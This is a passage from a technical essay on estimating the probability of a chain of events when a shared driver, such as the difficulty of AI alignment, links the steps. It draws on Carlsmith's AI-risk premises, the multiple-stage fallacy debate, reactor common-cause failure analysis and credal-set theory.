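where the sum runs over all values of z. This formula multiplies the steps' probabilities separately for each value of the driver and then averages the products. Someone who multiplies unconditional probabilities works in the opposite order. Each unconditional probability is already an average over the driver, and a product of averages usually differs from an average of products.

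For two steps the difference is a covariance. Write p₁ and p₂ for the steps' probabilities given z, E for an average over the driver, and m₁ and m₂ for the averages of p₁ and p₂, which are the unconditional probabilities. By definition,

Cov(p₁, p₂) = E[(p₁ − m₁)(p₂ − m₂)] = E[p₁p₂] − m₁m₂.

Since E[p₁p₂] is the probability that both steps occur,

P(both steps) = m₁m₂ + Cov(p₁, p₂).

The gap of 1/36 in Jeffrey's example is this covariance for a driver with two equally likely values. In that example the gap was an awkward by-product of making a set convex, but here the weights are the analyst's actual beliefs about the driver, so those beliefs also include the dependence between the steps.

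### When the plain product is too low

Chebyshev's association inequality gives a condition for the sign of the gap. If p₁ and p₂ both rise with z, or both fall, their covariance cannot be negative. Let z and z′ be independent draws from the driver's distribution. The differences p₁(z) − p₁(z′) and p₂(z) − p₂(z′) never have opposite signs, so their product is never negative, and neither is its average. Multiplying out the brackets shows that this average is twice the covariance.

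The result extends to any number of steps. If every step becomes more probable as z rises, so does the combination of the first two, which can then be treated as a single step when the third is added, and so on. The true probability of the whole chain is therefore at least the product of the steps' unconditional probabilities. By the same argument, each step is at least as probable given the earlier steps as it is unconditionally. Assuming this positive dependence raises the lower Boole-Fréchet limit to the product, and a driver that shifts every step's probability in the same direction is a good reason to assume it.

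The inequality also holds for two drivers, such as the arrival date of powerful AI and the difficulty of alignment, as long as they are independent and each moves the probabilities of all the steps in the same direction.

A shared driver can also make one failure more likely and another less likely. Suppose a hospital is equally likely to receive a severe or a mild storm forecast. A severe storm cuts the power 40 percent of the time and a mild one 10 percent. But the staff test the backup generator only when the forecast is severe, so it fails 1 percent of the time in severe storms and 5 percent in mild ones. The unconditional probabilities of a power cut and a generator failure are 25 and 3 percent, and their product is 0.75 percent. The correct probability of both is the average of 0.4 and 0.5 percent, or 0.45 percent, so the plain product is too high. In a longer chain, where the driver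 raises some steps' probabilities and lowers others, the product can be too high or too low.

### Six steps in two worlds

Suppose that each of six steps towards a catastrophe has a probability of 0.9 if alignment is hard and 0.5 if it is easy, and that the two worlds are equally likely (all of these numbers are invented). Each step then has an unconditional probability of 0.7, and 0.7⁶ is 0.118. The correct probability is

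0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.5⁶ = 0.274,

which is more than twice as high. Almost all of it comes from the hard world, since the easy world contributes less than one percentage point.

The chain rule gives the same answer, provided that the analyst updates on the earlier steps:

| Step | Probability of the hard world, given the earlier steps | Probability of the step, given the earlier steps | Correct product so far | Product so far with 0.7 every time |
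|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

In this example, the conditional probability rises from 0.70 to 0.88 only because each step that occurs is evidence that the world is hard, and no step causes another. After step 1, the probability of the hard world is 0.45/0.70 = 0.64, so the probability of step 2 is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.76.

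The size of the correction depends on how many steps the driver affects. If the driver affected only three of the six steps, and the other three each had a probability of 0.7 in both worlds, the correct figure would be about 15 percent. With twelve affected steps, the plain product would be 1.4 percent and the correct figure would be 14 percent.

The chain's probability also depends on how much the step probabilities differ between the two worlds. If six steps each have an unconditional probability of 0.7, the chain's probability can be anywhere from 0.118, if the driver has no effect, to 0.70, if every step is certain in one world and impossible in the other. An analyst cannot tell from the unconditional probabilities alone where in that range the chain lies.

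### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known complaint about chained estimates comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who described a "multiple-stage fallacy" in 2016. His main example was a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a probability of 50 percent, and arrived at about 2 percent. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance that Trump would pass the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Trump later won the nomination.

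Yudkowsky's first criticism is that people multiply unconditional probabilities when they should multiply conditional ones. He suspected that Silver had pictured the later stages without first imagining that Trump had already won the earlier ones. He added that even people who know the rule find it hard to update far enough on a success they have only imagined.

A shared driver could produce the pattern he describes. Suppose Trump's support was equally likely to be solid or soft, and that he would pass each stage with probability 0.86 if it was solid and 0.14 if it was soft. Every stage then has an unconditional probability of 50 percent, as in Silver's list. But the probability of passing all six is 20 percent instead of 1.6 percent, and after four successes the probability of passing the last two is 74 percent, the same as the market's.

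Other drivers would fit equally well, and traders had months of news as well as the four successes. One surprising nomination also does not prove that 2 percent was a bad forecast. But the example shows that six figures of 50 percent, if they are unconditional, barely constrain the probability of the whole chain.

Incomplete updating has a large effect too. In the two-world example, someone who moves each step's probability only half as far from 0.7 as they should gets 18 percent, which is closer to the naive 12 percent than to the correct 27.

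The other charges do not concern dependence. One is that people overlook alternative routes to the outcome, so that some of the listed steps are not necessary. The remedy is to add the probability of the other routes, as Carlsmith did with his extra percentage point or two. Another is that people avoid probabilities near 0 and 1, so a longer list of steps lowers the product, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to lengthen it. This can happen even when the steps are independent, in which case averaging over a driver would not help. If ten independent steps each have a true probability of 0.99, the chain's probability is about 90 percent, but a forecaster who never goes above 0.9 will put it at 35 percent or less.

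In practice it can be hard to tell which mistake someone has made, because a shared driver makes the later conditional probabilities high, and cautious people avoid high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later account of the idea, illustrates this with the last two stages of Trump's nomination. The market price implied roughly an 80 percent chance of collecting enough delegates and then a 90 percent chance of surviving the convention. Arbital argues that both figures might have sounded overconfident without a market price to support them.

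### Replies from Kaufman and Carlsmith

Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death could later be revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, replied that his probabilities had been conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For example, the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of the cryonics company are related, so his probability of bankruptcy assumed that society had not collapsed.

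He also rejected most of the other charges. He saw only one plausible route to revival, he had wanted cryonics to work, and he had set a threshold above which he would sign up before he built the model. But he admitted that the first version had too many "other" categories, which together accounted for a 75 percent chance of failure, and he later cut them back.

Kaufman agreed with Yudkowsky, however, that it is difficult to update far enough. He had tried to allow for this, reasoning for instance that the cost of simulating a brain was unlikely to be the obstacle, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. But he called the difficulty a real weakness of the method and a reason to take its predictions less seriously.

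One comment on Yudkowsky's post explains how the weakness might have affected Kaufman's estimate. His figures gave only about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, a likely explanation for the surprise would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make most of the later obstacles to revival smaller. The industry's success is therefore a shared driver, and a forecaster can easily miss it while working through some thirty conditional probabilities one at a time.

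Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses often estimate how many people will become customers by multiplying the rates at which people pass from one stage to the next, and he thought this works much better than guessing the overall rate. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because a business can measure each rate among the people who reached that stage, which makes its rates conditional automatically. A forecaster of something unprecedented has to imagine the condition, which Kaufman agreed is hard. He was right, though, that two examples are too few to show whether the method usually helps or hurts.

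Carlsmith acknowledged the same problems when he published his six probabilities, but replied that other methods have biases too. Someone who compresses an argument into very few premises, or estimates the conclusion directly, may lose sight of how many things the conclusion requires, and some outcomes do require many. As a check, he compared the result with his three-premise version and with versions that list ways to avoid catastrophe, and they agreed. Their agreement is weak evidence, because he had deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across the versions. He himself doubted that the exercise had removed much bias, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

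### Common causes and shared ignorance in reactors

Reactor safety analysts distinguish two kinds of shared driver. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, define a *common-cause failure* as the concurrent failure of two or more components through a shared cause and a mechanism that couples them. The driver here is an event in the plant, such as a flood, an earthquake, or a mistake that a technician repeats on several machines. The central question in one report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is how probable it is that an earthquake makes several components fail together.

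The other kind needs no physical event. Analysts usually estimate a pump's failure rate from pooled data on many similar pumps. If the true rate is higher than their estimate, it is higher for all of the pumps. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described this *state-of-knowledge correlation* in a 1981 paper on pitfalls in risk calculations. The driver is the unknown failure rate, so physically independent pumps can still be dependent for someone who doesn't know the rate.

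The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, last revised in 2017) covers this correlation in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) in detail. It requires analysts to model both kinds of driver, because allowing for one does not allow for the other. The two can also affect different groups of components. For example, a common cause might affect all the pumps in one system, while the shared ignorance extends to every pump of that type in the plant.

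The NRC gives an example with two valves in parallel, where the system fails if neither opens. Let X be the unknown probability that a valve fails to open. Because X is the same for both valves, the covariance between their failure probabilities is simply the variance of X, and the mean probability of system failure is

E(X²) = E(X)² + Var(X).

With data from Apostolakis and Kaplan, E(X) is 1.5 in 1,000. Squaring this gives a mean system failure probability of about 2.3 in a million, but the correct mean is 6 in a million, about 2.7 times as high. Treating the two probabilities as independent also understates the variance of the system's failure probability by a factor of about 50.

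The factor grows quickly with the analyst's uncertainty. Suppose X is lognormal, so that ln X is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then E(X) is exp(μ + σ²/2) and E(X²) is exp(2μ + 2σ²), so E(X²)/E(X)² is exp(σ²). Analysts usually describe the width of such a distribution by its *error factor*, the 95th percentile divided by the median. The 95th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.645 standard deviations above its median, so the error factor is exp(1.645σ).

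An error factor of 10 therefore gives σ = ln(10)/1.645 = 1.40 and exp(σ²) = 7.1. If each of two components has a mean failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the mean probability that both fail is about 7 in a million instead of 1 in a million. The ratio falls to 2.6 with an error factor of 5, close to the result for the valves, and to 1.6 with an error factor of 3.

In *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*, Song and Kim (2023) give the ratio for n components as exp(n(n − 1)σ²/2). For three components with an error factor of 10, the ratio is about 360. They compare the lognormal distribution with a gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance, and report a proof that the lognormal ratio is never smaller than the gamma ratio. For two components the ratios are identical, because only the mean and variance matter. For three components, their formula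 gives a ratio of about 94 for the gamma distribution.

The probability that two steps both happen depends only on their average probabilities and covariance, but with more steps it also depends on the shape of the driver's distribution, especially its upper tail. An analyst who knows the average probability of each of six steps and the correlation between every pair still can't calculate the probability that all six happen.

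### How much the correction matters

The effect can be tiny in a whole reactor. Choi (2018), *An Analytical SOKC Solver for Log-normal Distribution*, calculated the frequency of core damage for an example plant by summing over 24,083 combinations of failures, 3,641 of which contained components with a shared unknown rate. Including the correlation raised the total from 1.093 to 1.103 per million years, an increase of less than 1 percent, which was smaller than the random variation between simulation runs.

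The total barely changed because it is a sum dominated by combinations without the correlation. A chained estimate is a single product, so there are no other terms to dilute the effect. The reactor study therefore gives little reason to neglect a driver that affects most of the chain.

A small total can also be wrong because of what analysts left out. They commonly discard combinations of failures whose estimated frequency falls below some threshold, such as one in a billion per year. The NRC points out that if the estimate ignores the correlation, they may discard combinations that belong above the threshold. Someone could make the same mistake by multiplying a few unconditional probabilities, getting a very small number, and dismissing the scenario.

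Wilson and Hunt (2000) disputed the correction, arguing that the standard treatment of correlated data overstates the frequency of failure and that assuming no correlation gives a more realistic answer that is still on the cautious side. Whether they are right for a given plant seems to depend on what the spread of the distribution represents. If all the valves have the same failure rate and nobody knows what it is, the correction is necessary. If the spread describes real differences among the valves, knowing one valve's rate gives much less information about another's, and the correction is too large.

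In a chained estimate, someone might give a step a wide distribution because they are unsure how hard alignment is, or because they are unsure about something that matters only to that step. Only the first kind of uncertainty links the step to the others.

### Two ways to include the driver

One remedy is to ask for conditional probabilities, so that the forecaster doesn't have to name the driver or give it a probability. In the example with two worlds, the correct answers are the six figures from 0.70 to 0.88, and their product is the exact probability of the whole chain. But the forecaster has to update on the earlier steps in their head, and Yudkowsky and Kaufman agree that people don't do this well enough. It may help to ask before each step what the world would probably be like if the chain had got this far.

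The other remedy is to condition on the driver. The forecaster gives a probability for the hard world and a probability for each step in each world. They can give 0.9 for all six steps in one world and 0.5 for all six in the other, without updating after each step, because the formula already includes the updating. This takes thirteen numbers instead of six and works only for drivers the forecaster has thought of. If the steps are still related within a world, their probabilities there must also be conditional on the earlier steps.

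The simulation used in reactor safety is a version of the second remedy. On each run, the program draws the shared failure rate once and uses it for every component in the group. If it drew a separate rate for each component, the average result would equal the product of the means, however wide the distributions were. The same approach could improve Carlsmith's sampling from separate distributions. Each run would first draw a difficulty of alignment and then use probabilities that depend on it.

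An analyst should not correct for the same driver twice. The figures from 0.70 to 0.88 already include what the earlier steps reveal about the world. Multiplying them and then adding a covariance, or treating them as the means of correlated distributions, would make the result too high.

Two worlds are a crude description of most drivers, but they can capture much of the effect. Suppose the driver is continuous, so that each of the six steps has the same unknown probability, spread evenly between 0.4 and 1. The correct probability of the whole chain is then 24 percent. Ignoring the driver gives 12 percent. Splitting its range into two equal groups and using the average step probability within each gives 20 percent, and three groups give 22 percent. By Chebyshev's inequality, this grouping never overstates the probability of the chain when the driver moves every step's probability in the same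 direction.

The second remedy also works with ranges. Suppose each step has a probability between 0.85 and 0.95 in the hard world and between 0.4 and 0.6 in the easy one, and the worlds are still equally likely. Multiplying the ends of the ranges within each world and then averaging across worlds gives the chain a probability of 19 to 39 percent. Averaging first would give each step an unconditional range of 0.625 to 0.775, and the product of six such ranges is 6 to 22 percent. This interval excludes the 27 percent from the original example, which used the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.9 and 0.5.

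The probability of the hard world can also be a range. If it lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the step probabilities are again exactly 0.9 and 0.5, the chain has a probability between 17 and 38 percent. The calculation cannot be done only when the forecaster has no probability for the hard world, not even a range, because the average then has no weights.

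## Joint credal sets for steps with a shared driver

An analyst who cannot assign a probability to alignment being hard can still specify the steps' probabilities separately for hard and easy alignment. Each value of this shared driver fixes the probabilities of all the steps together, and the joint credal set contains one product distribution for each value, plus their mixtures. Unlike the strongly independent set, it leaves out products that pair one step's probability under hard alignment with another's under easy alignment. Leaving them out often does not change the range for the probability of catastrophe, mainly because the driver often moves all the steps' probabilities in the same direction.

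### Two urns with a common colour

Couso and colleagues call this property *independence in the selection*. Every extreme point of the joint set factorises, as under strong independence, but the set may lack some products of the marginal distributions. The first three of the four assumptions behind strong independence still hold, including the independence of the two random processes, but the fourth fails because the analyst knows of a link between the true distributions.

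Their example adds the condition that the seven balls of unknown colour, three in urn 1 and four in urn 2, all have the same colour. The urns therefore hold either 8 and 7 red balls or 5 and 3, so the joint set has two extreme points instead of four.

| Colours drawn | All seven red | All seven white | Range | Range under strong independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then red | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.56 | 0.15 to 0.56 |
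| White, then red | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 to 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.35 |
| Same colour | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.62 |

The probability range for drawing white then red shrinks almost to a point. When the seven balls are white, white is most probable from urn 1 and red is least probable from urn 2, so the two changes nearly cancel. The extra fact doesn't change the range for drawing two red balls.

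Drawing a red ball from urn 1 leaves the range for urn 2 at [0.3, 0.7], even though the draw is evidence that the seven balls are red. The joint set contains a mixture for every probability, from 0 to 1, that the seven balls are red. The draw raises every value strictly between 0 and 1, but the full set of values still runs from 0 to 1. The same thing happens in a chained estimate. When the two worlds were equally likely, each step that occurred raised the probability of the next, from 0.70 up to 0.88. If the probability of the hard world could instead be anything from 0 to 1, the range would be the same at every step, however many steps had already occurred.

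Cozman considers independence in the selection reasonable if the credal set contains a true distribution, or if several experts supply the set and agree to calculate only with distributions under which the steps are independent. The second case is common in chained estimates. Each expert gives a probability for every step, and the driver that labels the members of the set is the expert's name.

### Repetition independence

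Sometimes the steps also have the same unknown probability. If nothing else connects them, Couso and colleagues call this *repetition independence*, and the joint set is the convex hull of all products of a distribution with itself. Their example has two urns that both fit the description of urn 1 and contain equal numbers of red balls. If x is the proportion of red balls, the probability of drawing white then red is (1 − x)x, which is 0.25, 0.24, 0.21 or 0.16 for 5, 6, 7 or 8 red balls. Strong independence gives the wider range [0.10, 0.40]. The probability of drawing two red balls has the range [0.25, 0.64] under both concepts.

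This concept suits repeated trials of one process, such as several companies using the same safeguard with an unknown failure rate. According to Cozman, Walley calls it the type-2 product, which is easy to confuse with the type 2 of De Campos and Moral. Cozman's argument from exchangeability is more convincing here than for strong independence. The argument needs only one series of observations whose order does not matter, and each possible long-run frequency in that series is a value of the driver. However, it still requires every extreme point to put all its weight on a single frequency.

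### When the bounds equal the product

The urns suggest a general rule. Let pᵢ(z) be the probability of step i when the driver has the value z, and let lᵢ and uᵢ be the lowest and highest values of pᵢ(z) over the whole driver. If the steps are independent for each value of the driver, then

P(all steps, given z) = p₁(z) × … × pₙ(z).

No factor is below its lᵢ, so this product is never below l₁ × … × lₙ. It equals this bound if a single value of the driver gives *every* step its lowest probability. If no value does so, and every lᵢ is above zero, the product is always larger. The same reasoning applies to the upper limit, and mixtures do not change either limit.

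Multiplying the ends of the step ranges gives exact bounds when one driver value minimises every step and another maximises every step. Otherwise the true range can be narrower. A driver that raises all the steps together always satisfies this condition, but the steps don't have to rise together between those two values.

In two invented cases, step 1 has a probability of 0.9 or 0.5 and step 2 has a probability of 0.7 or 0.4. In the first case, the high values go together, so the possible pairs are (0.9, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.4). In the second case, the possible pairs are (0.9, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.7).

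| Joint set | Both steps | Exactly one step | Neither step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong independence, all four pairs | 0.20 to 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.58 | 0.03 to 0.30 |
| Driver moves both steps in the same direction | 0.20 to 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.30 |
| Driver moves them in opposite directions | 0.35 to 0.36 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 0.06 to 0.15 |

When the driver moves both steps in the same direction, only "exactly one step" has a narrower range than under strong independence. Its highest value under strong independence, 0.58, comes from the pair (0.9, 0.4), which cannot occur with this driver. The rule fails for this event because making a step more probable can make "exactly one" either more or less probable. For events that can only become more probable as each step does, such as "at least one step" or "at least three of the six", the rule works as it does for the whole chain.

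A same-direction driver has no effect on the bounds. The upper product already assumes the driver's worst value for every step, so a driver that makes all the steps worse together cannot raise it further. In the example of two equally likely worlds, the driver raised the chain's probability from 12 to 27 percent because the 12 percent was a product of averages, not of the ends of ranges.

### Values in between

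An analyst who considers only an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario may miss the highest joint probability when the driver moves the steps in opposite directions. Suppose the driver can also take a middle value, at which the steps have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.55. Both steps then occur with probability 0.385, which is higher than at either extreme.

A middle value is different from being undecided between the extremes. An equal mixture of the two extremes also gives the steps average probabilities of 0.7 and 0.55, but a joint probability of only 0.355.

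Couso and colleagues found a similar effect with their identical urns. A ticket pays $3 for red-then-white and $1 for two reds, so its expected value is 3x − 2x² dollars. The highest value for any possible urn is $1.12, with 7 or 8 red balls. If an analyst also allows every x between these two proportions, the maximum rises to $1.125 at x = 0.75, a proportion that no urn can have. Filling the gaps in a step's credal set can therefore change the maximum under repetition independence, so an analyst should fill them only if the driver can take the values in between.

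### Alignment difficulty, timelines and the pace of progress

For AI risk, the obvious shared driver is the difficulty of alignment. Carlsmith points out that the safety of different developers' systems can be correlated even without coordination, and he names the ease of alignment as one cause. Hard alignment makes his premise 3 (that safe systems are much harder to build) more probable almost by definition. It also makes premise 4 (that deployed systems cause enormous damage) more probable. For premise 5, permanent disempowerment, he thinks failures may continue even while society watches them get worse, especially if technical solutions don't keep up with more capable systems.

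If greater alignment difficulty raises the probabilities of all three premises together, the product range does not narrow, and the six invented conditional ranges still give 0.6 to 21 percent. The relation may be less simple, because Carlsmith also notes that people do not deliberately deploy systems whose misalignment makes them obviously useless. Moderately hard alignment might then be more dangerous than extremely hard alignment. If the same moderate difficulty is worst for every step, the upper bound would still be the product of the upper ends.

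Safeguards can share a driver too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions under which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and developers being unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety. In their example, ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together with probability 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, and 1 in 10 if the failures always coincide.

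In the second case, the 0.1 is an average over a hidden shared condition: every technique fails if it is present, and none fails if it is absent. Someone with no probability for that condition should give each technique a failure range of [0, 1]. Multiplying these ranges gives [0, 1], which is correct. Multiplying the ranges is safe only if each step's range includes its failure probability both with and without the condition. A range of [0.05, 0.15] around the average would give an upper bound of about 6 in a billion, which is far too small.

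Timelines are harder to classify. If the AI systems in Carlsmith's argument become feasible early, premise 1 is true by 2070, people have had less time to prepare, and more years remain in which the later premises could come true. Each of these raises the estimated risk. But *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers both how quickly alignment work would reduce the risk and *hardware overhang*, a surplus of computing power that could let AI capabilities jump once the right software exists. A later date allows more preparation but might also mean a larger surplus and a more abrupt jump.

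The arrival date is also awkward as a label, because any date before 2070 makes premise 1 certain and any later date makes it false. If the analyst assigns no probabilities to the dates, the probability of premise 1 has the range [0, 1], and the lower bound for the catastrophe is zero. The analyst therefore has to put some bounds on how probable the dates are. Suppose arrival before 2070 has a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and the rest of the chain has a probability of 15 percent if arrival comes early in that period and 5 percent if it comes late. The probability of catastrophe is then between 2.5 and 12 percent.

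The pace of AI progress is the best candidate for a shared driver that moves the probabilities of two steps in opposite directions. Carlsmith argues that weaker systems are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where people can correct them. If progress is gradual, the world might go through a series of increasingly damaging failures, contain each one, and respond with recalls, laws and international agreements. He compares the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Gradual progress could make damage on that scale more likely, because imperfect systems would be in use for longer, but less likely to grow into the disempowerment of humanity.

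Suppose premises 4 and 5 have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 if progress is gradual, and 0.5 and 0.6 if it is sudden. These are the ends of the earlier invented ranges, with the high end of each paired with the low end of the other. The probability that both premises hold is then between 0.16 and 0.30 instead of between 0.10 and 0.48, and the range for the whole chain narrows from 0.6–21 percent to 1–13 percent.

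This gain can mostly disappear when the probabilities for each pace are ranges, and few people would give exact ones. If premises 4 and 5 have the ranges [0.6, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.4] under gradual progress, and [0.5, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.6] under sudden progress, the range for the chain is 0.8 to 18 percent, which is hardly narrower than before.

The direction is also uncertain. Carlsmith's reasons for doubting premise 4 include that early warnings would probably come first and that the premise requires people to have failed to respond adequately. If gradual progress gives people time to respond, it lowers the probability of both premises, and the plain product is right after all. His comments support the effect on premise 5 more clearly than the effect on premise 4.

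### Building the joint set

When the driver does matter, an analyst can construct the joint set in four steps:

1. Choose the driver and list its values, including any intermediate ones that might be worse than the extremes.
2. Bound the probability of each value if possible. If not, allow everything from 0 to 1.
3. For each value of the driver, give every step a range that also assumes the earlier steps have occurred.
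4. Multiply the lower ends and the upper ends separately for each value, and then find the weights that make the average lowest and highest.

Write w(z) for the weight of the value z, and lᵢ(z) and uᵢ(z) for the ends of the range for step i at that value. The bounds are

lower = min Σ w(z) × l₁(z) × … × lₙ(z),

upper = max Σ w(z) × u₁(z) × … × uₙ(z),

where the minimum and maximum run over all the permitted weights. The bounds are exact if the analyst specifies the ranges separately for each value of the driver, and valid but perhaps too wide if not.

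In the same-direction case, let w be the probability of the driver value that makes both steps more probable, and suppose that w lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The probability of both steps is

0.63w + 0.20(1 − w),

which runs from 0.329 to 0.501. Someone who averages first gets an unconditional range of [0.62, 0.78] for step 1 and [0.49, 0.61] for step 2. Multiplying these gives 0.304 to 0.476. This range misses the top of the correct one, and its lower end is too low. By the mixture formula, the error is w(1 − w) × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 0.025 at both ends.

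Conditional ranges fix this. With bounds on w, the occurrence of step 1 does shift the range for step 2, from [0.49, 0.61] to [0.53, 0.64], and multiplying by the range for step 1 gives the correct 0.329 to 0.501. In the opposite-direction case, conditional ranges give 0.28 to 0.44, which is valid but much wider than the correct range of 0.353 to 0.357. Getting the narrower range requires including the driver in the calculation.

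The same method works when each step has a range of probabilities within each world. Suppose the two steps have the ranges [0.85, 0.95] and [0.6, 0.8] if alignment is hard, and [0.4, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.5] if it is easy. The probability that both steps occur is then between 0.51 and 0.76 in the hard world, and between 0.12 and 0.30 in the easy one. If the hard world has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the overall range is 0.24 to 0.62. With no bound on the hard world's probability, the overall range is 0.12 to 0.76.

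Existing software can do much of the computation for larger models. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (da Rocha and Cozman, 2013) describes a method due to Cano, Cano and Moral, which adds a *transparent variable* to the network for each credal set. Each value of this variable selects one extreme point of the set, which is an exact distribution. Any program for Bayesian networks can then process the result. A shared driver without a probability is a transparent variable that several steps have in common. Six steps with two extreme points each have 64 combinations to check if they vary separately, but only two if one two-valued driver controls them all. The paper's example network has only four variables but 3³⁰ combinations, or about 200 trillion.

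AI risk researchers already recommend networks of this kind, usually with exact probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes one with events such as "AI is misaligned" and "Safeguards fail". Jackson, Raman and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). They write that such networks have the advantage of making dependencies explicit, whereas simpler models often treat the variables as independent, but they warn that it is difficult to get well-calibrated numbers from experts.

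A shared driver adds to that difficulty, because six steps and two driver values require thirteen ranges. It is therefore sensible to ask first whether the driver raises or lowers the probability of each step. If the driver has no assigned probability and every step becomes more probable at the same end of the driver's range, six ranges, one per step and each covering all the driver's values, give the exact bounds for the chain. The additional questions are worth asking if some steps move in opposite directions or if the experts can bound the driver's probability.

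### A decision that flips

Suppose someone loses 100 if both steps occur, but can pay 50 to avoid the risk. Under the maxmin rule, they choose the option with the smaller worst-case expected loss.

| Joint set | Probability of both steps | Worst expected loss without paying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the two ranges | 0.20 to 0.63 | 63 | Pay 50 |
| Driver moves the steps in opposite directions | 0.35 to 0.36 | 36 | Take the risk |

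Any price between 36 and 63 produces the same reversal. The expected loss of 63 comes from the pair (0.9, 0.7), which cannot occur at any value of the driver. Someone who pays 50 to avoid the risk is protecting themselves against a situation they believe cannot arise. The choice of set also matters under E-admissibility, where both options are admissible with the product range but only taking the risk is admissible with the opposite-direction set.

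The analyst could be wrong about the directions. If they think the driver might have a third value, at which the steps have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, they have to include it. The worst expected loss is then 63 again, however far-fetched that value seems, because the members of the set have no weights. Even a rough upper bound on the third value's probability helps a lot. If that probability is at most 10 percent, the worst expected loss is 0.1 × 63 + 0.9 × 36 = 38.7, and taking the risk is still the better choice. The decision changes only if the third value could have a probability above 52 percent.

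The opposite mistake is also possible. In the same-direction case with w between 0.3 and 0.7, the correct worst loss is 50.1, so paying is the maxmin choice. Multiplying the unconditional ranges gives a worst loss of 47.6, which would wrongly favor not paying. The margin is small here, but the error would be much larger in a longer chain.

Someone who uses the opposite-direction set may also abandon a plan, because the set is not rectangular. In advance, the worst expected loss is 36 if they never pay and 45 if they pay only when step 1 occurs, so they plan never to pay. Once step 1 has occurred, the worst expected loss from not paying is 70, so they pay.

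### What "independent given the driver" means

All of these calculations assume that the steps are independent once the driver's value is known. That assumption has an exact meaning for single distributions but is ambiguous for credal sets. Couso and colleagues left conditional independence out of their comparison because it has even more possible definitions than unconditional independence. Moral and Cano (2002), in *Strong Conditional Independence for Credal Sets*, showed that even strong independence by itself can be extended to the conditional case in several ways. According to Cozman, these versions do not all obey the same general rules of independence.

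One difficulty is whether the choice of step probabilities at one driver value restricts the choice at another. da Rocha and Cozman give an example in which it does. Rewritten in terms of steps and a driver, it has two complete descriptions of the world, A and B:

| Description | Steps 1 and 2 at the first driver value | Steps 1 and 2 at the second driver value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.6 |
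| B | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.7 |

Under either description, the steps are independent given the driver. The driver's first value has a probability of 0.4 or 0.6, and either probability can be paired with A or B. A mixture could put a weight of 0.4 on A, with a probability of 0.4 for the first value, and a weight of 0.6 on B, with a probability of 0.6 for that value. The odds of A to B would then be 4 to 9 (0.16 to 0.36) given the first value and even given the second.

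The steps are no longer independent in this mixture, even given the driver's value. At the first driver value, both steps occur with probability 0.265, while the product of their separate probabilities is 0.260. The choice between A and B acts as a second, unobserved shared driver, because the occurrence of step 1 is evidence for B, and step 2 is more probable under B.

Whether the joint set still counts as conditionally independent depends on the definition. Under one definition, the extreme points of the set must factorise at each driver value separately. The joint set meets this condition because the mixture lies between A and B at each value. A stricter definition applies to complete descriptions, each covering both driver values, and requires every extreme description to factorise. The joint set does not satisfy it, because the mixture weights A and B differently at the two values and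 so does not lie between them as a whole. Da Rocha and Cozman adopt the first definition. They also advise against specifying complete descriptions directly, because doing so can introduce unforeseen extreme points.

This dispute matters little for the bounds on a chain. The lowest and highest probabilities of the catastrophe occur at extreme points of the full joint set, which includes the driver, and those extreme points factorise given the driver. The definition does matter when someone uses the independence for another purpose, such as deciding which evidence they can ignore once they know the driver.

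The simplest way to avoid the problem is to make the driver an explicit variable and specify the step ranges for each of its values. Rocchi, Stella and de Campos (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks*, note that there is still no single way to combine such ranges into a joint set, but they consider the strong extension a practical choice. Bronevich and Rozenberg (2025), in *D-separation for the strong extension and the main natural extension*, prove that d-separation remains valid for this extension. If the network has arrows from the driver to the steps and no other connections between the steps, they are therefore independent given the driver, as the calculation requires. Any other link the analyst has in mind between the ranges, such as two experts who disagree about everything at once, should be a second driver with its own values.

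## Whether experts' step estimates for AI risk move together

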